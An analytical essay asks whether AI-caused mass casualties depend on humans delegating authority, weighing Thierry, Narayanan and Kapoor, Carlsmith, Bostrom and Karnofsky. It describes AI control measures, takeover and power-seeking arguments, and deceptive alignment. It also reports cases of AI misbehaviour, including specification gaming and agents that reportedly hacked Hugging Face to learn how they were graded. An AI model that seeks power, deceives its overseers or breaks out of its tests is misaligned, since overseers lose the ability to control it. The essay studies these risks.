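# Does AI Need Human-Granted Authority to Cause Mass Casualties?

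## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Guillaume Thierry, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Bangor University in Wales, wrote in July 2023 that artificial intelligence could in theory kill large numbers of people, but that this depends "in large part on humans deciding to give it executive control". He makes this claim near the end of *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, a short article for general readers in The Conversation.

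The claim rests on the bottleneck thesis, which holds that AI-caused mass casualties depend mainly on human delegation. The thesis is attractive because, if it is true, people can prevent the worst by keeping AI in an advisory role, without first working out how to make the systems themselves trustworthy. Some critics expect a capable enough system to take control that nobody gave it. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, adds that businesses and armies have reasons to release AI systems on purpose, most plainly competition. An AI that controls nothing can also still help a person who intends to kill.

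In this dispute, mass casualties are deaths in the thousands or more from one event or campaign. Human extinction is a separate, more extreme outcome, though much of the older literature conflates the two or considers only the most extreme outcomes. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), for example, covers only AI that far exceeds human intelligence and first gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world completely. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) thinks it may be unwise to consider only total dominance, because an AI with a smaller advantage could still cause a catastrophe. The threshold used here, a few thousand deaths, is lower than either paper's.

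### AI agents and the authority people give them

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as opening web pages, running code, sending messages and moving money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, works through tasks with uncertain outcomes and interacts with its environment, all "with little to no human oversight". This definition combines how much an agent can do with how closely a person checks it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two. It gives the examples of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which may run all day with nobody watching, and an agent with many tools, which may stop repeatedly to ask its user what to do next. The paper concludes that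 autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is.

Capability is what a system can do when it has the means. Access is what it can reach (networks, credentials, money, machines), whether or not anyone meant it to. Power is the ability to change the world, and it requires both capability and access. Executive authority is permission to carry out decisions without a human approving each one. Delegation is giving a system that permission over some matter. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation similarly, as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that a proper delegation also settles who is responsible and who answers for the outcome.

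An agent's permissions may not match its access. A firm may authorise an agent to pay invoices but forget to give it the bank login, or authorise it to read one folder but leave the whole server open. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with as its "action space", meaning whatever the agent can reach. This grouping is convenient for engineers, but it obscures the case that matters for the bottleneck thesis, in which an agent can reach more than anyone permitted. Security engineers try to prevent this with the rule of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires.

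Authority also comes in degrees. Thierry's article, which Bangor University republished in full, gives the example of an AI that today guides someone through building a conservatory (a glass-walled room on the side of a house) and might later choose and pay the contractors. Filling in the steps between those two gives four levels.

1. Adviser. The AI draws up a plan, compares quotes and warns about the drains. The homeowner rings the builder and pays him.
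2. Proposer. The AI writes the contract and sets up the bank transfer, then waits. Nothing goes out until the homeowner presses a button.
3. Actor subject to veto. The AI tells the homeowner that it will hire the builder and pay the deposit at noon tomorrow. It goes ahead unless she stops it.
4. Actor without review. The homeowner sets a budget and goes on holiday. The AI hires, pays and, if need be, replaces the builder, and she finds out from her bank statement.

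The step from proposer to actor subject to veto matters most because it reverses the effect of silence. If a homeowner is asleep, the proposer can't go ahead without approval, but the actor can because nobody vetoes it. Executive authority begins at this step. Below it, a human is "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. Sotala notes in his discussion of robot weapons that the military phrase for supervision with a power to interfere is "on the loop".

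Vetoes and approvals work better in some situations than in others. A veto helps only if the person has time to use it or if somebody can undo the action afterwards, and nobody can undo a death. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Approval is vulnerable to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If a homeowner approves the fortieth payment without reading it, the AI is still formally a proposer but has more freedom in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the skills that checking requires.

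*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, from pure assistance up to "human-out-of-the-loop". Feng and colleagues have five and name each after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The word "approver" can mislead. That level ranks fourth because the agent asks only when it gets stuck or when an action counts as consequential, which makes it much freer than the proposer above, which asks every time. So a company that says a human approves what its agent does may mean only some of the agent's actions.

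Writers disagree even more about what counts as full autonomy, the top of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies the label to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and it is far less clear that no system of that kind is in operation. The four levels avoid this disagreement because they depend only on what happens when the person does nothing.

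### What "humans gave it power" can mean

Suppose the conservatory agent is a proposer, so it must wait for approval before it pays anyone. It comes across the homeowner's saved card details on her computer and pays the builder without approval. Did she give it the power to do that?

If "gave it power" means that she granted the agent formal authority to make the decision (the authority reading), the answer is no, because she withheld that authority. If it means that she gave the agent any access (the access reading), the answer is yes, because she let it use the computer on which the card details were stored. If it means that some human choice lies behind the event (the origin reading), the answer is also yes, because people built the agent, and it would have been yes whatever the agent had done. People who argue about the bottleneck thesis often have different readings in mind.

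Only the authority reading gives a clean test. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people should govern AI agents, defines an agent's authority as the set of behaviours that its mandate and the chain of delegation behind it allow. Anything the agent does outside that set is a violation. The paper also requires that someone establish the set independently of the agent's own policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions), because if investigators inferred the permission from the behaviour, every action would turn out to have been permitted. To run the test, investigators would write down what the agent may do, log what it does, and compare the two. Harm within the granted authority would fit the thesis, and harm outside it would count as evidence against the thesis. This doesn't require waiting for mass deaths, since small breaches are also evidence of how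 often systems exceed their authority. The agent incidents of 2026 are the obvious place to look for such breaches.

This is also the most natural reading of Thierry. He writes of humans *deciding* to give AI *executive* control, and he says the trouble starts when AI goes from adviser to executive manager.

The access reading is harder to test because every useful system has access to something. Even a chatbot can reach the person who reads its answers. If an agent used a security flaw to get into a machine that nobody had connected it to, a defender of the thesis could reply that somebody left the flaw there or gave the agent its first network connection. If such replies are always allowed, no case can count against the thesis. The reading becomes testable again if it covers only access that someone knowingly gave. This narrower reading supports keeping tools and connections away from AI,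 which would also remove most of what makes agents useful, while the authority reading supports leaving decisions to humans.

Uniarts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* presents a version of the origin reading held by a scholar named Schlienger, who says that people create AI, that it cannot operate independently, and that its dangers come directly from sloppy human thinking. This may well be right about who deserves the blame, but as a claim about what mass casualties depend on, it is true by definition. People make AI systems, so any death an AI system causes comes after a human choice, and no observation could show otherwise. Every bridge collapse likewise depends on somebody having built the bridge, but that doesn't explain why the bridge collapsed. Barrett and Baum do list the creation of the AI among the conditions for catastrophe, remarking that such a system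 will presumably not materialise out of thin air. They also list five other conditions, which are the ones people argue about.

A policy of not building the systems does follow from the origin reading. That is a serious proposal, but it is not Thierry's, since he says he was relaxed for years about AI as a guide or adviser. Someone who defends the thesis on the ground that humans are behind everything AI does, and then concludes that withholding executive authority would keep everyone safe, has mistakenly switched between readings. That conclusion needs evidence beyond the trivially true premise.

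### Necessary conditions and bottlenecks

The authority reading still allows two different claims. One is that delegation is necessary, so AI never causes mass casualties if humans never delegate. The other is that delegation is the bottleneck, meaning that tightening it would lower the risk more than tightening any other factor. By writing "in large part", Thierry commits himself to something like the second claim but not to the first.

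A factor can be necessary for a harm without being a good target for prevention, or the reverse. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but fire services don't try to prevent fires by removing it. Faulty wiring is not necessary, since houses also burn for other reasons, but in a street of badly wired houses, fixing it may be the best way to prevent fires.

Fault trees make the difference precise. A fault tree is a diagram with the disaster at the top and the events that could combine to cause it below. Events joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the outcome above them, so blocking any one is enough to prevent it. If the gate is an OR gate, any one event can produce the outcome, so all of them must be blocked. Barrett and Baum place six conditions under their top event, all joined by AND, including the failure of containment and the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals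 safe. Risk analysts then look for what *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the disaster. A factor is necessary if it appears in every minimal cut set.

Sotala gives reasons to think that delegation is not necessary. He lists three ways an AI system could come to act autonomously, any one of which is enough. It could escape, its owners could release it, or it could stay contained while people follow its recommendations so faithfully that it effectively makes every decision. Only release is a formal grant of authority. If either of the other two is possible at all, delegation sits under an OR gate and is not necessary. It could still be the bottleneck if the other two are unlikely enough.

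The literature gives little help in estimating how unlikely this is. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities in their fault tree because many of the quantities were too uncertain. A decade later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still hard to use for deciding which safeguards should come first.

### A simple model of the risk

A small model can locate the disagreement, though it cannot supply the missing numbers. It uses three probabilities over a fixed period, such as the next ten years. Let G be the chance that humans grant some AI system enough authority to cause mass casualties. Let A be the chance that, if they do not, a system gains that authority anyway, either by escaping or because people fall into the habit of obeying it. Let h be the chance that a system with this authority causes mass deaths. The value of h depends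 partly on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend, and partly on what killing at that scale physically requires.

There are two routes to disaster. Either humans make the grant and the harm follows, with probability G·h, or they do not, a system gets the authority regardless, and the harm follows, with probability (1 − G)·A·h. Adding the two gives

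Risk = G·h + (1 − G)·A·h

The table uses illustrative values of G = 0.2 and h = 0.05, neither of which anybody has measured. It compares a world in which ungranted authority is very rare with one in which it has a 50% probability.

| | A = 0.001 | A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with G = 0.2 | 1.004% | 3% |
| Risk after all grants end (G = 0) | 0.005% | 2.5% |
| Fall in risk from ending all grants | about 99.5% | about 17% |
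| Fall in risk from bringing A to zero instead | about 0.4% | about 67% |

Thierry is right in the left-hand world, where restraint in delegation is worth far more than almost any other measure. In the right-hand world, five sixths of the risk would remain even if everyone practiced that restraint perfectly.

The share of the risk that disappears when grants end is G(1 − A) / (G + (1 − G)A). Because this expression doesn't contain h, two people can disagree about how deadly AI would be and still agree on whether delegation is the bottleneck, or agree about the deadliness and disagree about the bottleneck. In general form, the last two rows of the table show that ending grants reduces the risk more than ending ungranted gains exactly when G is larger than A. A believer in the thesis therefore only has to think that people are more likely to hand over authority than a system is to get it without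 them, even if escape is possible.

In the model, halving h reduces the risk more than halving either of them. Halving h always halves the risk, while halving G cuts it by nearly half in the left-hand world and by about 8% in the right-hand one. So anyone who calls delegation the bottleneck must also believe that h is hard to reduce, either because nobody knows how to make systems reliably safe or because the physical obstacles to mass killing are already as high as they will get.

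The model makes two questionable simplifications. It uses the same h on both routes, although a system that took its authority against human wishes is probably more dangerous than one that received it. If h were 0.5 on the ungranted route and 0.05 on the other, ending grants in the left-hand world would remove about 95% of the risk instead of 99.5%, which changes little. The model also treats G and A as independent. In practice, an agent that already handles a company's payments without review holds credentials that could help it gain further access, so small grants raise A. That favours Thierry, because delegating less would then lower both terms.

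Harm by people who use AI needs a separate term, U, which G does not affect. Its size depends on uplift, meaning how much an AI's help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other sources of help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists uplift studies among the evidence that risk models must incorporate, and describes the modelling of frontier AI risk as still nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. As long as all the probabilities are small, U can be added to the sum. If U is 0.02, again for illustration, in the case where A is 0.001 and delegation looked like nearly the whole problem, ending every grant of authority removes only about a third of the risk. Nearly all the rest comes from people who use AI only as an adviser.

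## The case that human delegation is the bottleneck

### Thierry's argument

The Conversation published Thierry's article on 31 July 2023, when the arrival of ChatGPT had led some experts and industry leaders to warn of human extinction. Thierry is less concerned with how intelligent AI might become than with the role people give it, and he wants it only to advise. In the full text on Bangor University's site, he argues that good decisions depend on emotion, which AI lacks, and that an intelligent system without empathy or a moral compass would be "the perfect psychopath".

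In his example, someone asks an AI to resolve the climate crisis. Humans cause the pollution, so the system might conclude that there should be far fewer humans. If the AI is only an adviser, a person reads this conclusion, is horrified and ignores it. If it has executive power, "there might not be anything to stop it from proceeding".

Thierry also thinks people look for the danger in too few places. Nuclear command is the obvious one, but an AI that ran food farms could cause a famine, and one that ran heating systems could switch them off in midwinter. He adds air traffic control and bank accounts, since shutting down accounts across whole regions could set off civil unrest everywhere at once. People don't think of a heating network as a weapon, so they may hand it over without much thought.

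Most of these posts are too small to cause mass casualties on their own. A firm that puts an AI in charge of its district heating endangers its own customers. Deaths would reach the thousands only if one system ran many networks, or if many copies failed in the same way during the same cold spell. So the danger depends on whether people grant authority and on how much of it they concentrate in one system.

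The argument doesn't really need the part about emotions. Rulers with ordinary human feelings have ordered massacres, so emotion is an unreliable safeguard, and a machine without feelings might have other safeguards, such as training that makes it refuse to harm people. Thierry only needs to claim that an AI may reach a lethal conclusion and that a person who reads it before anyone acts will usually notice the danger and refuse. This is plausible for the climate plan, which nobody could miss, but less plausible for the farms. Thierry imagines the system moving the controls so gradually that no human notices until the crops are past saving, but a farm manager who followed slightly wrong advice every week would lose them too.

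In one scenario in the article, the AI needs no executive control. Thierry suggests that a sufficiently intelligent AI could fake an attack on a country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders would then retaliate. The leaders would make that decision themselves, based on false information, so the AI would only need a way to get the information to them.

On the authority reading, Thierry's own example is a counterexample to the claim that delegation is necessary. His weaker claim still holds if faked attacks are much less likely than reckless grants of authority. He may well be right about that, since fooling the leaders of a nuclear state is surely harder than being given control of a heating system. But false information can take the place of authority whenever a person bases a decision on something an AI can influence, which is common. The model in the previous section has no term for this,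 since the AI never gains authority (G or A) and the leaders are not using it to do harm (U). Keeping AI in an advisory role does nothing to prevent this kind of harm, because an adviser is well placed to deceive.

### Capability, power and control

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, give a much fuller defence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

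"AI as Normal Technology" discusses capability and power, in much the same senses as the previous section, rather than intelligence, which it considers too poorly defined to compare across species. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

The fear of losing control of AI rests on a short causal chain in which capability grows, more capable systems acquire more power, and humans lose control of the powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably grow indefinitely, which leaves the second and third steps to prevent. People who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doubt that anyone can stop such a system from acquiring power, so they work on alignment, which tries to ensure that even an arbitrarily powerful system won't act against human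 interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring power, because a system with little power can't do much harm, even if it is brilliant and its aims are terrible.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, and should, so that the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. If a bank requires two people to sign every large transfer, an AI that doubles its programming skill still can't approve one.

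Their controls come mostly from older branches of engineering. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order and pay for supplies. Auditors test the agent before it starts and periodically afterwards. Monitoring software watches its orders and alerts a person to unusual ones. A circuit breaker halts everything once spending passes a limit, and a fail-safe makes a malfunctioning agent fall back on a fixed rule, such as repeating last month's order. Under least privilege, the agent can access the supply catalogue and one bank account but no patient records. The hospital can also hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it. Newer ideas from AI research include having a simple, reliable AI supervise a more capable but less reliable one.

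This hospital has already made the mistake by Thierry's standard, because its agent acts and nobody reviews most of what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think a standard like his would fail in practice. They argue that if a person must approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe product wins the market. Thierry wants people to withhold executive authority, while Narayanan and Kapoor would let people grant a good deal of it, provided that each system has little access and somebody can stop it. Their version is more realistic about what firms will do. It is also harder for firms to follow, because someone has to set the limits correctly in every deployment, whereas "advise only" is a single rule that anyone can understand.

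### Is power just intelligence under another name?

A critic could say that Narayanan and Kapoor have merely renamed intelligence, and on one common definition of the word, the critic would be right. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel accepts that he had defined intelligence as power. He now thinks that power comes more from "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you" than from scheming. He points out that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

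Patel supports only this premise of the bottleneck thesis. He grants that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. His evidence is also limited, because presidents and physicists all fall within the human range of intelligence, and a weak correlation within that range is poor evidence about a system far outside it.

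Narayanan and Kapoor give a different answer to the charge of renaming. They deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. People adopt new tools, including AI, so better AI also makes the people who have to control it more capable. They admit exceptions where speed decides the outcome. In chess, a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few real tasks resemble chess. In those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole.

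This is a good answer because it replaces a dispute about words with a prediction that could turn out false, that people with AI will keep up with AI alone. The prediction assumes that the AI helping people is trustworthy. Using a second copy of the same model to check a model's work provides a less independent check than it seems.

### Where the argument is weakest

Preventing capability from turning into power depends on people giving power only to systems that deserve it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do this because a system must prove reliable in minor work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owners shut it down and redesign it. By this reasoning, people would never give Thierry's climate AI its job, because it would already have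 misread many smaller instructions.

This filter is better at catching incompetent systems than deceptive ones, which might behave well while the stakes are low and turn harmful once they have enough power. This is known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They note that defenders can examine a system's internals and that advances in AI also improve the detection of deception.

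In November 2025, however, Kapoor and Narayanan made a significant concession. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement published in Asterisk magazine, sets out where they agree with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Both sides agree that on the current trajectory AI systems will continue to be misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". If that is right, a system's good record in minor roles is weak evidence of how it will behave in a major one. Safety then depends almost entirely on the external limits, which have to hold even against a system that passed every test.

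An AI could get around external limits by persuading the people who maintain them. If it could persuade its operators of anything, it would hardly need access of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They discount some existing tests because the participants had little to lose by complying. In one study of dangerous capabilities, researchers asked some participants only whether they believed a claim. Others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity without being persuaded.

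Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* writer, objects that human abilities evolved on the savanna and that nothing suggests they reached the maximum possible there. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their 2025 guide that he has missed their premise. They define human ability to include training and tools, both of which keep improving.

Even if the prediction is correct, it isn't enough to support the argument. Human fraudsters already persuade many people to act against their own interests, so an AI that was only as persuasive would be dangerous if it could work on thousands of people at once. In the faked nuclear attack, the AI has to make a leader falsely believe that missiles are on their way. He may then think that retaliation serves the country's interest, so the AI doesn't have to overcome his self-interest.

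The 2025 guide also holds that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and gives this as a reason to worry less than others do about the speed of progress. An incident in 2026 counts against the idea that danger begins with deployment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they did the damage. A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The incident doesn't discredit their list of controls, which a laboratory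 can apply to a test as well as to a product.

The argument's largest gap on mass casualties is military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude it because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need a deeper analysis. They argue that competition between countries need not make civilian AI reckless, and compare it with nuclear power, where a careless country mostly suffers its own accidents and there was no arms race. They acknowledge that there was one in nuclear weapons. The fullest defence of the thesis therefore leaves out militaries, which already have the means to kill thousands of people, and Thierry gives them only a few sentences.

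Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. The Asterisk statement defines strong AGI as systems that do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* side thinks this is more likely than not. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, until all calculations about what it can't do are moot. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the need to learn from the real world would slow any such process, but they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. That admission is awkward because they also say that the growth of capability matters less than what people do with it.

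### What the view recommends

These problems weaken the practical advice less than they weaken the theory. The *AI 2027* writers reject the theory, but they join Narayanan and Kapoor in the Asterisk statement in saying that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. Both sides also say that people should not give AI enough power to pose a catastrophic risk if it turns out to be misaligned. They disagree about how long this advice will be enough. The *AI 2027* writers expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and they think it is essential to solve alignment before then.

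Narayanan and Kapoor also want to avoid concentrating power in any one system or company. Their example is a single agent that controls almost every consumer device and could cause a catastrophic loss of data. For the same reason, they oppose some proposed safety measures. A chatbot that could read its user's search history might spot malicious requests better, but it would also have far more access than its task requires.

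Limits on an AI's authority do not stop a person who uses AI to attack others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify government restrictions on what companies may release. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption in high-stakes work, one of their main reasons for calm about other AI risks, doesn't protect against misuse. For that, they rely on the balance between attack and defence, and on what society does to shift it.

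Kapoor and Narayanan argue against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation could rely on controlling a physical material, enriched uranium, and it still took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy. AI has no equivalent material. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access by a few months at most. They accept that such a delay can be useful if defenders use it to prepare.

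Kapoor and Narayanan instead want resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, with defences close to where the harm would occur. A biological attack depends on materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information. Governments can therefore improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and track dangerous materials, and both measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. The model for computer security is the response to the early internet worms, when companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and patched faster. Tools that find software flaws automatically have been free to everyone for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals and power grids, which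 often lack the capacity to defend themselves.

In the earlier model, these measures reduce h and U but leave G unchanged. So even the strongest defence of limiting AI's power does not make everything depend on delegation. It treats any single choke point as brittle and favours several barriers.

Resilience measures have often come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when malware first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. A similar delay in biosecurity could kill people. They also call the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming, and partly blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. Their plan therefore requires governments to get much better at building resilience, possibly within the few months before a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone.

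## The case that capable systems could take power nobody gave them

In the model above, A is the chance that a system gains lethal authority nobody granted it, and G is the chance that people hand that authority over. The bottleneck thesis holds only if A is smaller than G. Several writers think A is large, because they expect a sufficiently capable system to have both a reason and the means to take control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the starkest version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion.

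The argument is a chain of five claims:

1. Some AI system has aims that conflict with ours.
2. Those aims give it a reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
3. It can gain those resources through computer networks, money and people.
4. It can turn them into physical effects.
5. It withstands the human response.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split a similar argument into six premises and estimated how likely each was to come true by 2070. He gave 65% to suitably capable systems becoming possible and affordable, 80% to strong incentives to build them if so, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Those three multiply to about 21%, and his total was roughly 5%, so he gave about a one in four chance that, if the first three hold, the systems would seek power on a huge scale,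 nearly all humans would permanently lose theirs, and this would count as an existential catastrophe. A year later he raised the total to more than 10%. He calls these numbers unstable and warns that splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the total, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability.

His numbers also don't measure mass casualties. A system could take over mostly peacefully, for example by selling services that everyone wants, and a failed attempt could kill thousands of people.

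### Aims that conflict with ours

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or recognize that killing people is wrong. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could have an enormous amount of that skill even if its only final goal were to calculate more decimals of pi.

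The thesis only concerns what is possible, but the argument needs a system that somebody would actually build. Carlsmith gives a more practical reason to expect one. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward something that usually goes along with it. One AI that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained to grasp objects, learned to place its hand so that it looked to people as if it was grasping. Mistakes like these are easy to fix in weak systems but harder to foresee in stronger ones, because people want advanced AI precisely for its ability to find solutions they would not have thought of.

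The system could also understand what its developers meant and still not do it. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, relays an example that Yudkowsky uses. People can know that evolution shaped them to reproduce, yet very few men donate to sperm banks as much as they can.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, disputes how much follows from this. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview, he agrees that today's systems are misaligned, but he sees a huge gap between doing things developers dislike and trying to take over the world. He points out that humans also have plenty of ugly drives, yet they do useful work and mostly live under the law. As Karnofsky understands him, Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to reshape the world ruthlessly in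 pursuit of some goal, so that any error in its goals is fatal. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand why Yudkowsky expects this and has failed.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor expect misalignment to continue on the current trajectory, so the disagreement is about whether flawed aims lead AI systems to seek power.

### Why almost any aim could be a reason to seek power

The usual argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system whose only goal is to calculate pi will produce no more digits if its operators switch it off or give it a new goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate faster. A capable planner could reach these conclusions without a built-in fear of death or love of property. Bostrom lists self-preservation,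 protection of the goal itself, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as useful for nearly any goal.

Giving a system a modest goal may not keep it from seeking more resources. Suppose a system has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the system has no better use for the resources and loses nothing by using them, it has no reason to stop.

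OpenAI saw a simple version of this when it trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the room, and the hiders locked away ramps that were useful only to their opponents. As Carlsmith points out, though, nobody was trying to discourage this behavior, whereas developers of a commercial product would be.

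One objection is that people have goals too, and most of them aren't trying to conquer anything. Carlsmith replies that this has to do with how hard power is to get. Few people will spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A more capable system would find power easier to get, and so would have more reason to take it. Bostrom accepts that an agent without an easy way to expand, or with rivals as strong as itself, may not find expansion worthwhile.

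Carlsmith thinks training might still produce a system that never considers such plans. The system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet consistently ignore this. He calls this "a delicate dance", but he also says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. A toy example illustrates the idea behind such theorems. An agent can go left to one final outcome, or right to a room from which it can reach any of three others. If the four outcomes are assigned values at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by going right three times out of four. With n outcomes on the right, the share is n/(n + 1). If going left represents being switched off, most goals favour staying on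 because it leaves more options open.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. Even the toy case shows a wide gap between this kind of proof and the conclusion the takeover argument needs. "Most goals" here means most goals picked at random, whereas developers push a system towards particular behaviour, however imperfectly. Keeping options open, as a person does by opening a savings account, is also a very weak form of power-seeking. The mathematics supports Bostrom's point that a planner may find power useful, but it doesn't show how far a trained system would go to get power, or that the system would push humans aside.

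Evidence from real systems has begun to matter more than the theorems. Karnofsky said in the 80,000 Hours interview that researchers were looking for models that tried to get money for themselves or set up copies nobody could shut down, but had mostly not found any. He thought later training methods might well produce such models. A year after the interview, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took access nobody had given them, though apparently not to gain lasting control.

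### Gaining power through networks, money and people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that could take power using "cognitive superpowers". It could improve its own design, break into software all over the world, manipulate people, grow rich quickly and invent weapons that beat any army. Karnofsky wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, partly for readers who doubt that such an AI is possible. He argues that AI no smarter than a skilled human could be enough to take power, because there could be so many copies.

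His calculation works because training a system takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ basic computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. By using as much computing again as the training took, the company could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines, or find ways to run on fewer.

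Both inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If running a copy took a hundred times the resources Karnofsky assumes, the company would still have around three million workers who never sleep. A more serious doubt is whether numbers would be enough. Carlsmith notes that a system that outperforms the best individual workers does not necessarily outperform the best human organisations, which would have their own good technology, including AI that works as intended. The copies would also have to share an aim and act on it together, and Karnofsky guesses that coordination, especially between AIs at different companies, would be one of their main obstacles.

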